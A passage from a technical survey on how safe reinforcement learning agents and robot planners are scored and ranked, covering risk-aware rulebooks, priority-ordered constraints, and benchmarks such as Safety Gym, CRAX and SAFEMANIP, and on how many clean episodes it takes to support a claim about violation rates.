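A rulebook ranks trajectories after the event, when everyone's movements are known, but a car has to choose beforehand. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure turns the range of possible violation scores into one number. It might be the mean, the worst case, CVaR, or *value at risk*, the level that the score stays within with a chosen probability. The rule's new score is:

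max(0, risk − threshold)

The new score for a rule measures only the excess over its threshold, so all options within the threshold tie on that rule and the lower-priority rules determine their ranking. These ties don't cause cycles because the threshold is fixed. The new scores form an ordinary rulebook, so the earlier proof still applies.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. One of them might step into the road, and is more likely to if the car slows down, because slowing looks like giving way. The severity of a collision is the square of the car's speed at impact.

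| Manoeuvre | Chance of collision | Severity if it happens | Mean severity | Distance out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 0 m |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 0 m |
| Brake hard | 0% | no collision | 0 | 0 m |
| Swerve | 0% | no collision | 0 | 1 m |

Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort rank below both, with no order between them. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of collision, keeping the car's speed is best because it breaks no other rule. If the designer accepts no chance of collision, the car should brake hard, or swerve if the lane rule's threshold allows a 1 m deviation. If the designer limits the worst-case severity to 200 and doesn't accept the 1 m deviation, slowing gently is best, even though it has the highest chance of collision and the highest mean severity.

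The order of the rules is the same in all these cases, so a priority order doesn't determine how the car should behave unless someone also chooses the risk measures and thresholds. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no manoeuvre is best under every choice. The example has only four possible scenarios with made-up probabilities, and real traffic would be much harder to model. Existing planning methods for rulebooks carry over directly only when the risk measure is the mean and a trajectory's violation score is the sum of the scores of its parts.

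### An experiment with conflicting constraints

*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a simulated agent can't satisfy all its constraints. The paper's method, TierCEM, is a planner, not a trained policy. It generates 1,200 random action sequences, discards those that violate the first constraint, then those that violate the second, and so on. If a constraint would eliminate every remaining sequence, TierCEM instead picks the 24 that violate that constraint least. It then generates new sequences similar to these and repeats the process ten times.

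In the main test, a marked lane leads to the goal but runs through a forbidden area, so the agent has to leave the lane or enter the area to reach the goal. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ranked progress towards the goal as the top constraint, then ran 20 episodes with staying in the lane ranked second and 20 with avoiding the area ranked second. They compared TierCEM with planners that maximise a weighted sum and with constrained cross-entropy, which puts meeting all the constraints before the task but doesn't rank them.

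| Method | Reached the goal | Violated the higher of the two constraints | Violated the lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Weighted sum, weights tuned to the order | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Constrained cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the researchers moved progress to the bottom of the order, TierCEM never reached the goal. It stalled instead, which satisfied both constraints because an agent that stays where it is doesn't leave the lane or enter the forbidden area. A tester who looked only at violations would have ranked this version first. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues note that stalling doesn't happen when the agent has momentum and can't stand still. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem when their car stopped behind the parked vehicle because minimum speed had the lowest rank. They propose a rule for reaching the destination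 that ranks above lane keeping but below staying on the road and obeying the maximum speed limit.

Ranking progress above every constraint can lead to unnecessary violations. In a second task, the agent pushes a block to a goal through a similar arrangement of lane and obstacle. With the obstacle ranked above the lane, TierCEM was outside the lane 65% of the time. Constrained cross-entropy got the block about equally close to the goal while violating each constraint less than 0.5% of the time, so most of TierCEM's violations were avoidable. TierCEM did better than constrained cross-entropy when the goal was further away. At the greatest distance, it left the block 31 pixels from the goal on average, compared with 88 for constrained cross-entropy.

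Roldan Sanchez and colleagues argue that a priority order saves the work of tuning weights. This advantage looks modest in the lane test. The tuned weights had a ratio of 25 to 1, and several other pairs with ratios of 10 or 20 to 1 led to violations of the higher-priority constraint in at most 2 of 20 episodes per order. TierCEM also needed tuning. Reducing the initial spread of its random sequences by a quarter cut its successes from 5 of 5 episodes to 2 with one order and none with the other. When the lane was narrower and ranked below the obstacle, TierCEM reached the goal in only 2 of 10 episodes.

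The case for an explicit order was stronger when the planner had to predict the block's movements from images. With the lane ranked above the obstacle, TierCEM was outside the lane 3% of the time, compared with 26% for the planner with weights of 25 to 1. But TierCEM also left the block three times as far from the goal.

### Priority orders and weighted sums

A weighted sum can reproduce a priority order if the costs are whole numbers with an upper limit. Suppose the robot can scrape a wall for at most 100 steps per trip. If each step too close to a person has a weight of 101 and each step of scraping a weight of 1, no amount of scraping can outweigh one step too close to a person. With continuous costs, no weight is large enough to guarantee the order. If the weight is 101, for example, a difference of 0.001 on the first constraint counts for less than a difference of 0.2 on the second.

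The main argument for an explicit order is that designers don't have to express different harms in the same unit. They can decide that contact with patients matters more than scraped paint without working out how much more. The order is also easier to check, because a hospital manager can read and object to it, whereas a list of weights is hard to interpret without knowing the range of each score. Skalse and colleagues add that there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward that never encourages an agent to favour a less important objective.

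The main argument against a strict priority order is that people rarely hold preferences this strict. Almost anything a robot does near people carries some tiny risk to them, so under a strict order that risk would determine nearly every choice. Such an order can also produce harsh results. Censi and colleagues' liability rule puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that someone else causes, so that a car will hit an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into oncoming traffic. Taken literally, the rule would also have the car accept a severe crash caused by another driver to avoid a slight scrape of its own making.

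Thresholds and slack soften the order, but they bring back the kind of judgement about amounts that the order was supposed to avoid. Even so, a hospital can probably decide how much risk to patients is acceptable more easily than how many scrapes are as bad as one close pass. It makes sense to keep strict priority for harms that nobody would knowingly trade, and to use weights among constraints of equal rank, as rulebooks allow. The hospital could put avoiding contact with people first, with a small threshold, then delivery, then avoiding scrapes to the walls, so that the robot would interrupt a delivery to avoid hitting a patient but not to avoid scraping a wall.

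## Rules for ranking agents by reward and violation

Ranking agents by violation alone can put one that does nothing first, such as the planner that stalled instead of reaching its goal. Benchmarks therefore use both return and violation. Safety Gym and CRAX both prioritize the cost limit over return.

### Feasibility first, then dominance

Ray and colleagues compare agents in Safety Gym by two rules:

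1. Every agent that exceeds the limit ranks below every agent that meets it.
2. Among agents that meet the limit, one *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and better on at least one of them. Both agents must have trained for the same number of steps.

A policy is *feasible* if it meets its constraints, so this order puts feasibility first, as the constrained Markov decision process does. Here are four invented hospital robots with a limit of 25:

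| Robot | Return | Mean cost after training | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 30 | 20 | 0.04 |
| F | 25 | 10 | 0.05 |
| G | 20 | 24 | 0.02 |
| H | 60 | 26 | 0.03 |

H ranks last, although it has twice the return of any other robot. E dominates F because it has a higher return and a lower cost rate. F's final cost is half of E's, but this doesn't improve its rank, because the final cost only determines whether a robot passes or fails. Neither E nor G dominates the other.

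The rules don't rank agents that exceed the limit, so a robot with a cost of 26 and one with a cost of 260 both just fail. The obvious remedy is to rank failing agents by how far they exceed the limit.

### Safety Gym's scores and its 2019 results

A return of 30 may be excellent on one task and poor on another, so comparing algorithms across tasks requires a common scale. Ray and colleagues use PPO as the reference agent and divide each result by PPO's:

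normalised return = J / J_PPO

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C_PPO − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ_PPO

J is the return, C the mean episode cost, d the limit and ρ the cost rate. The constant ε, one millionth, prevents division by zero. Suppose PPO has a return of 40 and a cost of 125, and another algorithm has a return of 20 and a cost of 35. With a limit of 25, the other algorithm's normalised return is 0.5 and its normalised violation is 10/100, or 0.1.

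They average these scores over tasks and seeds, then use the averages to compare algorithms much as they would compare single agents. An algorithm's average violation should be zero or "within noise of zero". Among algorithms that roughly achieve this, one dominates another if it has a higher average return and a lower average cost rate.

Their 18 tasks used three simulated robots: a simple one called Point, a wheeled one called Car and a four-legged one called Doggo. Each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. The limit was 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. These are the 2019 averages:

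| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods, even though its return was more than twice theirs, because its excess cost was 59% of PPO's. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

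Ray and colleagues give no cut-off for zero violation, so whoever ranks the agents has to decide whether 0.018 and 0.026 count as zero. Normalised violation is never negative, so random variation around the limit can only raise the average above zero. Almost any algorithm that operates close to its limit would therefore fail a requirement of exactly zero.

CPO's poor result surprised Ray and colleagues, because CPO had outperformed Lagrangian methods in the paper that introduced it. Later work suggests that the implementation was partly responsible. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared their own implementation of CPO with OpenAI's older one. On four navigation tasks, the older version's cost was 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit, and the new version's was 1.1 to 1.8 times. The new version still failed all four and earned less return, but it met the cost limit on all six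 tasks that restricted speed.

### Wins and safe tasks in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues use a simpler scheme for CRAX's eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. An algorithm is safe on a task if its final policies have a mean cost below 25. The safe algorithm with the highest return gets a *win*. For each algorithm, they report the number of wins and the percentage of tasks on which it was safe.

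The experiments covered seven methods that account for cost, with PPO for comparison. Three of these methods are new here. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward, PPOSauté adds the remaining safety budget to the state, and CRPO tries to raise return when the estimated cost is within the limit and to lower cost when it is not.

| Algorithm | Wins (of 24) | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
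| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% |

Tomilin and colleagues consider P3O and FOCOPS the strongest. A hospital that puts safety first might well prefer PPO-Lagrangian, which failed only one of 24 tasks but often earned little return. The scheme has no rule for how many wins make up for a failed task.

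Under this rule, unlike Safety Gym's dominance rule, costs below the limit do not affect which agent wins. On the easiest level of a point-circling task, CRPO won with a return of 114.5 and a cost of 24.7, while PPOCost had a return of 103.8 and a cost of 11.9. Many users would give up 9% of the return to halve the number of unsafe events.

A win also counts the same whatever the margin. On the hardest level of a task where a six-legged robot has to walk without using certain legs, P3O won with a return of only 0.1 because the other safe algorithms all scored 0.0 and had, in effect, not learned the task. PPO, which ignores the limit, got its two wins on tasks where it happened to stay within it.

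An algorithm's number of wins also depends on which other algorithms are included. CRPO has three wins and PPO-Lagrangian has two. Without FOCOPS, three of its six wins would go to PPO-Lagrangian and none to CRPO, so PPO-Lagrangian would lead CRPO by five wins to three, although neither algorithm's results had changed. In a direct comparison under the same rules, PPO-Lagrangian beats CRPO on 18 tasks, loses on five and ties on one.

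Tuning can also change which algorithm ranks first, so a ranking compares particular versions of the algorithms. On the easiest block-pushing task, FOCOPS ranked first with a return of 64.3, ahead of PPO-Lagrangian's 26.6. In a separate test, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a setting that controls how far PPO-based methods can change the policy in one update. PPO-Lagrangian's return rose to 81.2 at a cost of 24.9, which would have put it first.

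### Costs just above the limit

People usually object to ranking by feasibility first because a tiny difference in cost can decide the ranking. On the easiest goal-reaching task in CRAX, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, but it lost to PPO-Lagrangian, which had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, just within the limit. FOCOPS also had a slightly higher return than unconstrained PPO, with a quarter of PPO's cost. In another run with less training, FOCOPS had a return of 36.8 and a cost of 24.8, which would have beaten PPO-Lagrangian.

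Close calls like this are common because constrained algorithms tend to use most of the permitted cost. PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO failed 27 times in total, and in 20 of those cases the cost was no higher than 27. This table re-scores the same policies with a pass mark of 27:

| Algorithm | Wins: below 25 | Wins: up to 27 | Safe: below 25 | Safe: up to 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
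| P3O | 8 | 7 | 71% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 6 | 83% | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 5 | 58% | 88% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 | 96% | 100% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 1 | 79% | 100% |

PPOPID looks much less safe than PPO-Lagrangian with a pass mark of 25 and exactly as safe with one of 27. The re-scoring doesn't show what would happen if the algorithms trained with a limit of 27, since they would probably use the extra allowance.

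A defender of the rule can reply that if 25.1 is acceptable, the designer should have chosen a higher limit, and that adding a tolerance only moves the problem from 25 to the new cut-off. This reply is good when the limit is a legal requirement or the point at which harm begins, but weaker for CRAX, where 25 is a benchmark setting that the user can adjust.

When the limit is on expected cost, one can also estimate how much return an agent would lose by eliminating a small excess. An operator could bring FOCOPS within the limit by making the robot stand still in one episode out of 200. If standing still yields no reward or cost, the mean cost falls from 25.1 to 24.97 and the return from 37.2 to 37.0, which is still higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. PPO, which had a return of 36.6 and a cost of 100.4, would have to stand still in three episodes out of four, reducing its return to about 9.

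The correction multiplies the return by d/C whenever the cost C exceeds the limit d. The penalty grows with the excess, so it seems fairer than a pass-or-fail rule for this kind of constraint. It wouldn't be valid for a constraint that has to hold in every episode.

### Dependence on the reference agent

Dividing by a reference agent's results makes every score depend on that agent. Ji and colleagues avoid this for costs by dividing them by the cost limit, so a score of 1 means the cost is exactly at the limit, but they still divide returns by PPO's. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark of simulated robots, divides return, cost and cost rate by the results of TRPO, which, like PPO, ignores costs.

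The choice makes a large difference for TRPO-Lagrangian on Ji and colleagues' humanoid task. Its cost was 59.85 with a limit of 25, and PPO's was 959.76. For this comparison, PPO also stands in for TRPO in the GUARD formula:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | (59.85 − 25) / (959.76 − 25) | 0.037 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 59.85 / 25 | 2.4 |
| GUARD | 59.85 / 959.76 | 0.062 |

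The policy's cost was more than twice the limit, and its score is only 0.037 because PPO exceeded the limit by much more. A reader who saw only the score would probably think that the policy had almost met the limit. If PPO had met the limit, Safety Gym's formula would have exaggerated small violations instead. A cost of 26, which is one above the limit, would then give a violation of 1/0.000001, or one million.

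A harder task can also make algorithms look safer. When Zhao and colleagues replaced stationary hazards with "ghosts" that move towards the robot, TRPO's cost rose. Most constrained algorithms then had lower normalised costs, which they interpret as safer behaviour. But if TRPO's cost rises from 10 to 30 and another algorithm's rises from 5 to 9, the second algorithm's normalised cost falls from 0.5 to 0.3, although it violates the constraint almost twice as much. The original costs are needed to tell whether its behaviour became safer.

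For returns, the danger is a reference agent that barely learns the task. PPO's return on one of Ji and colleagues' pushing tasks was only 0.82. RCPO, another constrained algorithm, earned 4.35, which gives it a normalised return of 5.30. Ji and colleagues list the scores for each task, so a reader can check how much this one matters in an average over their 20 easier navigation tasks:

| Average normalised return | RCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
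|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Without the pushing task | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| All 20 tasks, each score capped at 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

RCPO ranks higher only because PPO did badly on one task. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by capping normalised returns at 1, but the cap also hides any real improvement over the reference agent.

The proposed solution for negative returns is less convincing. It shifts all the returns in an experiment upwards before dividing by TRPO's return, so one algorithm's poor result can raise another's score. Suppose TRPO earns 10, a second algorithm 4 and a third −2. Without the third, the second scores 4/10, or 0.4. With it, every return rises by 2 and the second scores 6/12, or 0.5.

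Even when all returns are positive, the ranking can depend on the reference agent. Suppose algorithm G earns 8 on one task and 4 on another, while algorithm H earns 4 and 8. If the reference agent also earns 4 and 8, dividing each return by the reference agent's gives G an average of (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 and H an average of 1. If the reference agent earns 8 and 4, the averages swap. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, gives a tie in both cases. It produces the same ranking whichever reference a tester uses, but it requires positive returns, and several of the algorithms in these benchmarks had zero or negative ones.

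### Averages that hide a failing task

An agent's average cost over several tasks can be within the limit even when its cost on one task is far above it. Ji and colleagues report that all their constrained algorithms had average costs within the cost limit of 25 on the six tasks with speed limits. TRPO-Lagrangian's average was 24.4, even though its cost on the humanoid task was 59.85.

Ray and colleagues prevent this kind of cancellation by calculating the excess on each task before averaging. For TRPO-Lagrangian, this would give an average excess of 5.8 instead of zero. But their averages can still hide large differences between robots:

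| Algorithm and measure | Point | Car | Doggo | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, violation | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.065 | 0.593 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, return | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, return | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 | 0.331 |

On Doggo, CPO had a larger violation than PPO, even though PPO was not trained to meet the limit. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit fairly well but earned no return. Neither agent would be much use for controlling a four-legged robot, but the overall averages do not show either result.

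Counting safe tasks, as CRAX does, can hide repeated failures on one kind of task. P3O was safe on 71% of tasks but exceeded the safety limit on all three levels of the circling task. CRPO exceeded it on all three levels of a task that requires a humanoid to run within a speed limit. The best remedy is to publish the result for every task, as Ji et al. and Tomilin et al. do, and to state the worst result next to any average. A hospital, for example, can then check the results for the tasks most like its own.

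### Pairs that dominance leaves unranked

Dominance often can't rank two agents, especially when there are many measures. If two agents' results on k measures were unrelated and had no ties, the chance that one agent was better on all of them would be 1/2^(k−1), or one half for two measures and one eighth for four. Higher return usually comes with lower safety, so the real chance is often lower.

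Whether one agent dominates another can also depend on the choice of tasks. Ray and colleagues recommend six of their 18 tasks for researchers with limited computing power. On those six, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates PPO-Lagrangian, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. The difference of 0.001 in cost rate is far too small to support a firm conclusion. TRPO-Lagrangian also dominates on the Point tasks, but not on the Car tasks, the Doggo tasks or all 18 together.

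One way to get a complete ranking is to combine the measures. When Ji and colleagues compare different implementations of an algorithm, they divide the average return by the average cost. This ratio ignores the limit, so an agent that breaks the limit can rank above one that stays within it. With costs measured as multiples of the limit, an agent with a return of 0.9 and a cost of 1.5 scores 0.6, while one with a return of 0.5 and a cost of 0.9 scores 0.56. A nearly motionless robot could also get a huge score, because its cost would be close to zero.

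Some agents are not comparable, so it is better to treat the undominated ones as a shortlist and let the user weigh the trade-off. Across the 18 tasks, choosing TRPO-Lagrangian over PPO-Lagrangian adds 0.091 to the normalised return and 0.020 to the normalised cost rate. TRPO-Lagrangian is therefore the better choice for a user who gives a unit of cost rate less weight than about 4.5 units of return. A hospital that trains its robots in a simulator might ignore the cost rate and choose TRPO-Lagrangian.

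### Several limits and whole curves

Testing agents at several cost limits shows whether their ranking depends on the limit the benchmark used. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted its cost to each. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return considerably more than loosening it to 35 increased it. This fits Boutilier and Lu's proof that budgets have diminishing returns.

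They varied the limit for only one algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show whether P3O or FOCOPS would keep their places at other limits. An invented example illustrates what could happen:

| Limit | Return of algorithm G | Return of algorithm H | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22 | 12 | G |
| 25 | 30 | 29 | G |
| 35 | 33 | 40 | H |

A benchmark with a limit of 25 would rank G first and would not show H's large advantage at 35. If the tester uses enough limits, they can draw a curve of return against cost for each algorithm. If one curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm is better at any limit in the range. If the curves cross, as they do here, users can still find the better algorithm at their own limit.

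The curve should plot each policy's actual cost, not the limit used in training, because the two can differ. The curve also helps with the comparison between costs of 25.1 and 24.9. Suppose an algorithm produces one policy with a cost of 20 and a return of 34, and another with a cost of 30 and a return of 40. Choosing between them with equal probability for each episode gives an expected cost of 25 and an expected return of 37. The tester can therefore compare algorithms at exactly the same cost even if none of their policies has that cost. As before, this works only for limits on expected cost.

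The main drawback is the extra computing, since training at three limits takes three times as many runs. Policies that take the budget as an input, like those of Carrara and colleagues, could provide the whole curve from one training run if their actual costs followed the requested budgets closely enough. Otherwise, a few limits around the one that matters to the user are probably enough. Reducing the curve to a single number, such as the area under it, would again require someone to decide how much weight each limit deserves.

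## Unequal opportunity to violate and sampling error

All of these ranking rules use the violation figures without adjustment. But an agent can get a lower figure because it had fewer chances to violate the constraints, or because the test was too short for its violations to show up.

### Fewer chances to violate

Suppose two hospital robots make 100 trips each, and the only danger is a crowded waiting room. Robot J crosses the room on 90 trips and comes too close to someone on 9 of them. Robot K usually gets stuck before reaching the room, so it crosses on only 10 trips and comes too close to someone on 3 of them.

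| Measure | Robot J | Robot K | Safer robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close passes per 100 trips | 9 | 3 | K |
| Close passes per 100 crossings | 10 | 30 | J |

K does less harm now. But if an engineer repaired its navigation and it crossed as often as J, it would come too close on about 27 trips out of 100.

Stalling is the extreme case, like the planner that satisfied both its constraints by standing still. Ending an episode early also leaves a policy fewer chances to violate a constraint. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues end the episode when a walking robot falls over, so a robot that falls after 20 steps can break a speed limit at most 20 times. On a task with hazard zones along a path, they add a cost for falling, which makes falling a less attractive way to avoid hazards.

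Some tasks pose little danger to any agent. On the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, even unconstrained PPO ended training within the safety limit, so meeting the limit there is weak evidence of safety. Running an agent that ignores the constraints is an easy way to check whether a task tests them at all.

### Violations per opportunity

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, divide violations by opportunities. Their benchmark scores robot arms on 50 of the RoboCasa365 kitchen tasks and 40 LIBERO tabletop tasks, with 50 episodes per task. Each safety rule has a trigger. For example, once the arm grasps an object, it must hold it stably until it lets go, so every new grasp is an opportunity to break the rule. For each rule they count the triggers N, the violations V and the time steps spent in violation U, and report:

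violations per opportunity = V / N

unsafe time per opportunity = U / N

An ordinary monitor for such a rule stops at the first violation, because nothing later can make the rule true again. Their monitor resets after the robot recovers, so it can count repeated violations in one episode. One trigger can also lead to several violations. For instance, after the arm touches raw food, it may touch several clean objects before anything gets washed. V/N for this rule was between 1.15 and 1.96, so it isn't a probability.

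The share of kitchen episodes with at least one violation rose from 12% on single-skill tasks to 60% on the longest ones. The rate of violations per opportunity also rose, from about 0.03 to about 0.075, so the policies handled opportunities worse on long tasks. Dividing by opportunities helps to show this, because more opportunities alone could have raised the share of episodes with a violation by as much. If each opportunity carried an independent 3% chance of a violation, an episode with 4 opportunities would contain at least one violation 11% of the time, and an episode with 30 would contain at least one 60% of the time.

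The measure works less well when the policy itself creates opportunities to violate a rule. An unintended contact triggers the collision rule, and the policy violates the rule if the contact lasts too long. An arm with 10 unintended contacts and 2 violations scores 0.2. An arm with 100 unintended contacts and 5 violations scores a better 0.05, although it collided more often and broke the rule more often.

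This seems to have affected one of their comparisons. They tested three versions of the policy GR00T N1.5 that differed in their training data. Success rose from 17.8% in the worst version to 54.7% in the best, while violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. Violations fell by 26%, but so did opportunities, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy had less exposure without becoming more reliable. That is correct, but training on examples of the test tasks also halved the number of collision opportunities. Fewer unintended contacts are surely a gain in safety, which violations per opportunity don't reflect.

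Violation rates for individual rules also moved in opposite directions while the total stayed flat. Grasp violations fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per opportunity, while spills and missed containers rose from 0.038 to 0.082. Collisions and unsafe starts to an action accounted for 88% of all opportunities to violate a rule, so they dominate any total that pools the rules.

On both sets of tasks, ranking the policies by violations per opportunity gave the same order as ranking them by the share of unsafe episodes. Huang and colleagues also report that on the kitchen tasks the most capable policies were the most prone to violations, even per opportunity. This is weak evidence, because they compared only five policies and the correlation of 0.66 is not statistically significant. On the tabletop tasks, the more successful policies were clearly safer.

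### Coverage

A rate per opportunity can be based on very few opportunities, or on only the easy ones. Huang and colleagues therefore also report *coverage*. They take the safety rules that people triggered when demonstrating a task and calculate the share that the policy also triggers at least once. If the demonstrations triggered eight rules and a robot arm that freezes early triggers two of them, its coverage is 25%, and having no violations of those two rules is no evidence about the other six.

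They also found that failed kitchen episodes had more triggers than successful ones on tasks of similar complexity, but covered fewer different rules. The arms were retrying, grasping again and bumping into things without getting further into the task. Failed episodes also had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per opportunity. A tester needs both the number of opportunities and the coverage, because an episode can have many opportunities to violate a few rules and none to violate the others.

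Coverage is also biased, because it assumes the human demonstrations show the right way to do the task. A policy that finds a route with fewer hazards triggers fewer rules, so it gets lower coverage, as a policy that stalls does. A single trigger is also enough for a rule to count in full. Coverage is useful as a warning alongside a violation rate, but it is a poor objective to maximise.

A small experiment with prompts illustrates the need for such a warning. Huang and colleagues gave one policy its usual instructions, then added a short request to work safely, and then a long list of safety rules:

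| Prompt | Success | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 43.9% | 71.8% |
| Short safety request | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| Long list of rules | 6.9% | 65.1% |

The long list prompt had the lowest violation rate, but it cut violations by only 9% while cutting success by 84%, so it mostly stopped the arm from completing its task. The paper describes this test as exploratory. Elsewhere it reports different figures for the same training setting (54.7% success and violations in 35.5% of episodes), so the results of this test are best compared only with each other.

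### Comparison at equal return

Another approach is to compare agents only when they do equally well at the task. Suppose one hospital robot has a return of 30 and a cost of 20, and another has a return of 10 and a cost of 8. If the first had a cost of 5 earlier in training, when its return was also 10, it was the safer of the two at that level of performance, even though its cost is now higher.

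In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) use this method on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Their algorithm learns from a controller that avoids unsafe states. To compare it with older algorithms, they recorded the return and the largest pole angle after every 100 training episodes, grouped these records by range of return, and averaged the angle within each range. Their algorithm had smaller angles than the others in most ranges and at the maximum return of 500.

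This prevents an agent from looking safe merely because it performs badly, but it introduces other problems:

- Some ranges are empty for some algorithms, because no record had a return at that level.
- An algorithm that reaches a high return only briefly competes on those few records, and the comparison doesn't penalise it for losing that performance afterwards.
- Equal return doesn't guarantee equal exposure. One robot may earn 30 in the crowded waiting room and another may earn 30 in empty corridors.

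Return and angle are also linked in CartPole. In the standard version, the return is the number of steps before the episode ends, and the episode ends if the pole tilts past 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track. Every episode that ends because the pole tilted too far therefore has a largest angle of at least 12 degrees. At returns below 500, the average angle depends partly on which kind of failure was more common. The comparison at a return of 500 is the most informative, since neither failure happened there.

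### Counting goals reached safely

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) combines task success and safety in one metric, the *safe goal count*. This is the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches its goal and stays within every cost limit. An agent that stalls scores zero, as does one that reaches the goal by breaking a limit.

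Girstl and colleagues tested a new algorithm, SafeDSR, on mazes with one, two or three rooms and a limit of 5 unsafe steps per episode. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten seeds. In the one-room maze, two older algorithms reached the goal safely in over 80% of episodes by the end, compared with about 70% for SafeDSR. In the larger mazes only SafeDSR did well, reaching the goal safely in over 60% of episodes with two rooms and over 30% with three. Some of the other algorithms had learned to avoid the unsafe areas so thoroughly that they got stuck in corners. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned SafeDSR and ran most of the older algorithms with default settings, which may explain part of the gap.

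Because the count covers a fixed number of steps, it favours agents that finish quickly. Take two robots that always reach the goal:

| Measure over 500,000 steps | Direct route | Safe detour |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per trip | 50 | 100 |
| Trips | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Goals reached safely | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Goals reached with a violation | 2,000 | 0 |

The count of safe goals ranks the direct route first, despite its 2,000 violations. The safe goal rate, the share of trips that reach the goal safely, ranks it second, at 80% against 100% for the other route. Girstl and colleagues report both measures.

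One extreme episode can't distort the count, which they regard as an advantage, but the count also ignores how bad a violation was. A trip with a cost of 6 and one with a cost of 500 both score zero, and so does a trip on which the robot harmlessly ran out of time. Huang and colleagues lose less information by reporting separate shares for safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures.

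Liu and colleagues report the reward an agent collects before its first violation. Misbehaving after that point can't raise the score, but the score can still favour an agent that violates over one that doesn't. In a 100-step episode, an agent that earns 1 per step and first breaks a constraint at step 61 scores 60, while an agent that earns 0.5 per step and never breaks it scores 50.

### What zero violations can prove

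Even with equal exposure, a clean test record doesn't mean a violation rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. If the true rate were above this bound, at least one violation would have occurred in at least 95% of such tests.

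| Clean episodes | The true rate may still be up to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hospital that accepts violations on at most 1% of trips needs 299 trips without a violation to be 95% confident that a robot meets that limit. If one trip contains a violation, the hospital needs about 470 trips in total. It has to choose the number of trips in advance, because a tester who keeps adding trips until the robot passes will eventually pass some robots that exceed the limit.

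The precision of a violation rate depends on the number of real opportunities to violate the constraint. If a robot completes 100 clean trips but enters the waiting room on only 10 of them, its violation rate in the waiting room may still be as high as 26%. Steps are a poor substitute for episodes because the steps of one trip depend on each other. A hundred trips of 1,000 steps each give much less information than 100,000 independent trials. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues resampled whole episodes when they calculated the uncertainty of their rates per opportunity.

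A clean record proves even less about mean cost, because a rare episode can have a very high cost. Safety Gym's limit, for example, is 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. After 100 clean episodes, the true share of violating episodes may still be 3%, and if every step of those episodes were unsafe, the mean cost would be about 30. Proving that the agent meets the limit of 25 therefore takes 119 clean episodes.

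### How many episodes it takes to separate two agents

Comparing two agents is harder than checking one. Suppose one robot has a true violation rate of 1% and another has 2%. If a tester runs each robot for 100 episodes and ranks them by number of violations, the ranking will be wrong in 18% of such tests and tied in another 21%.

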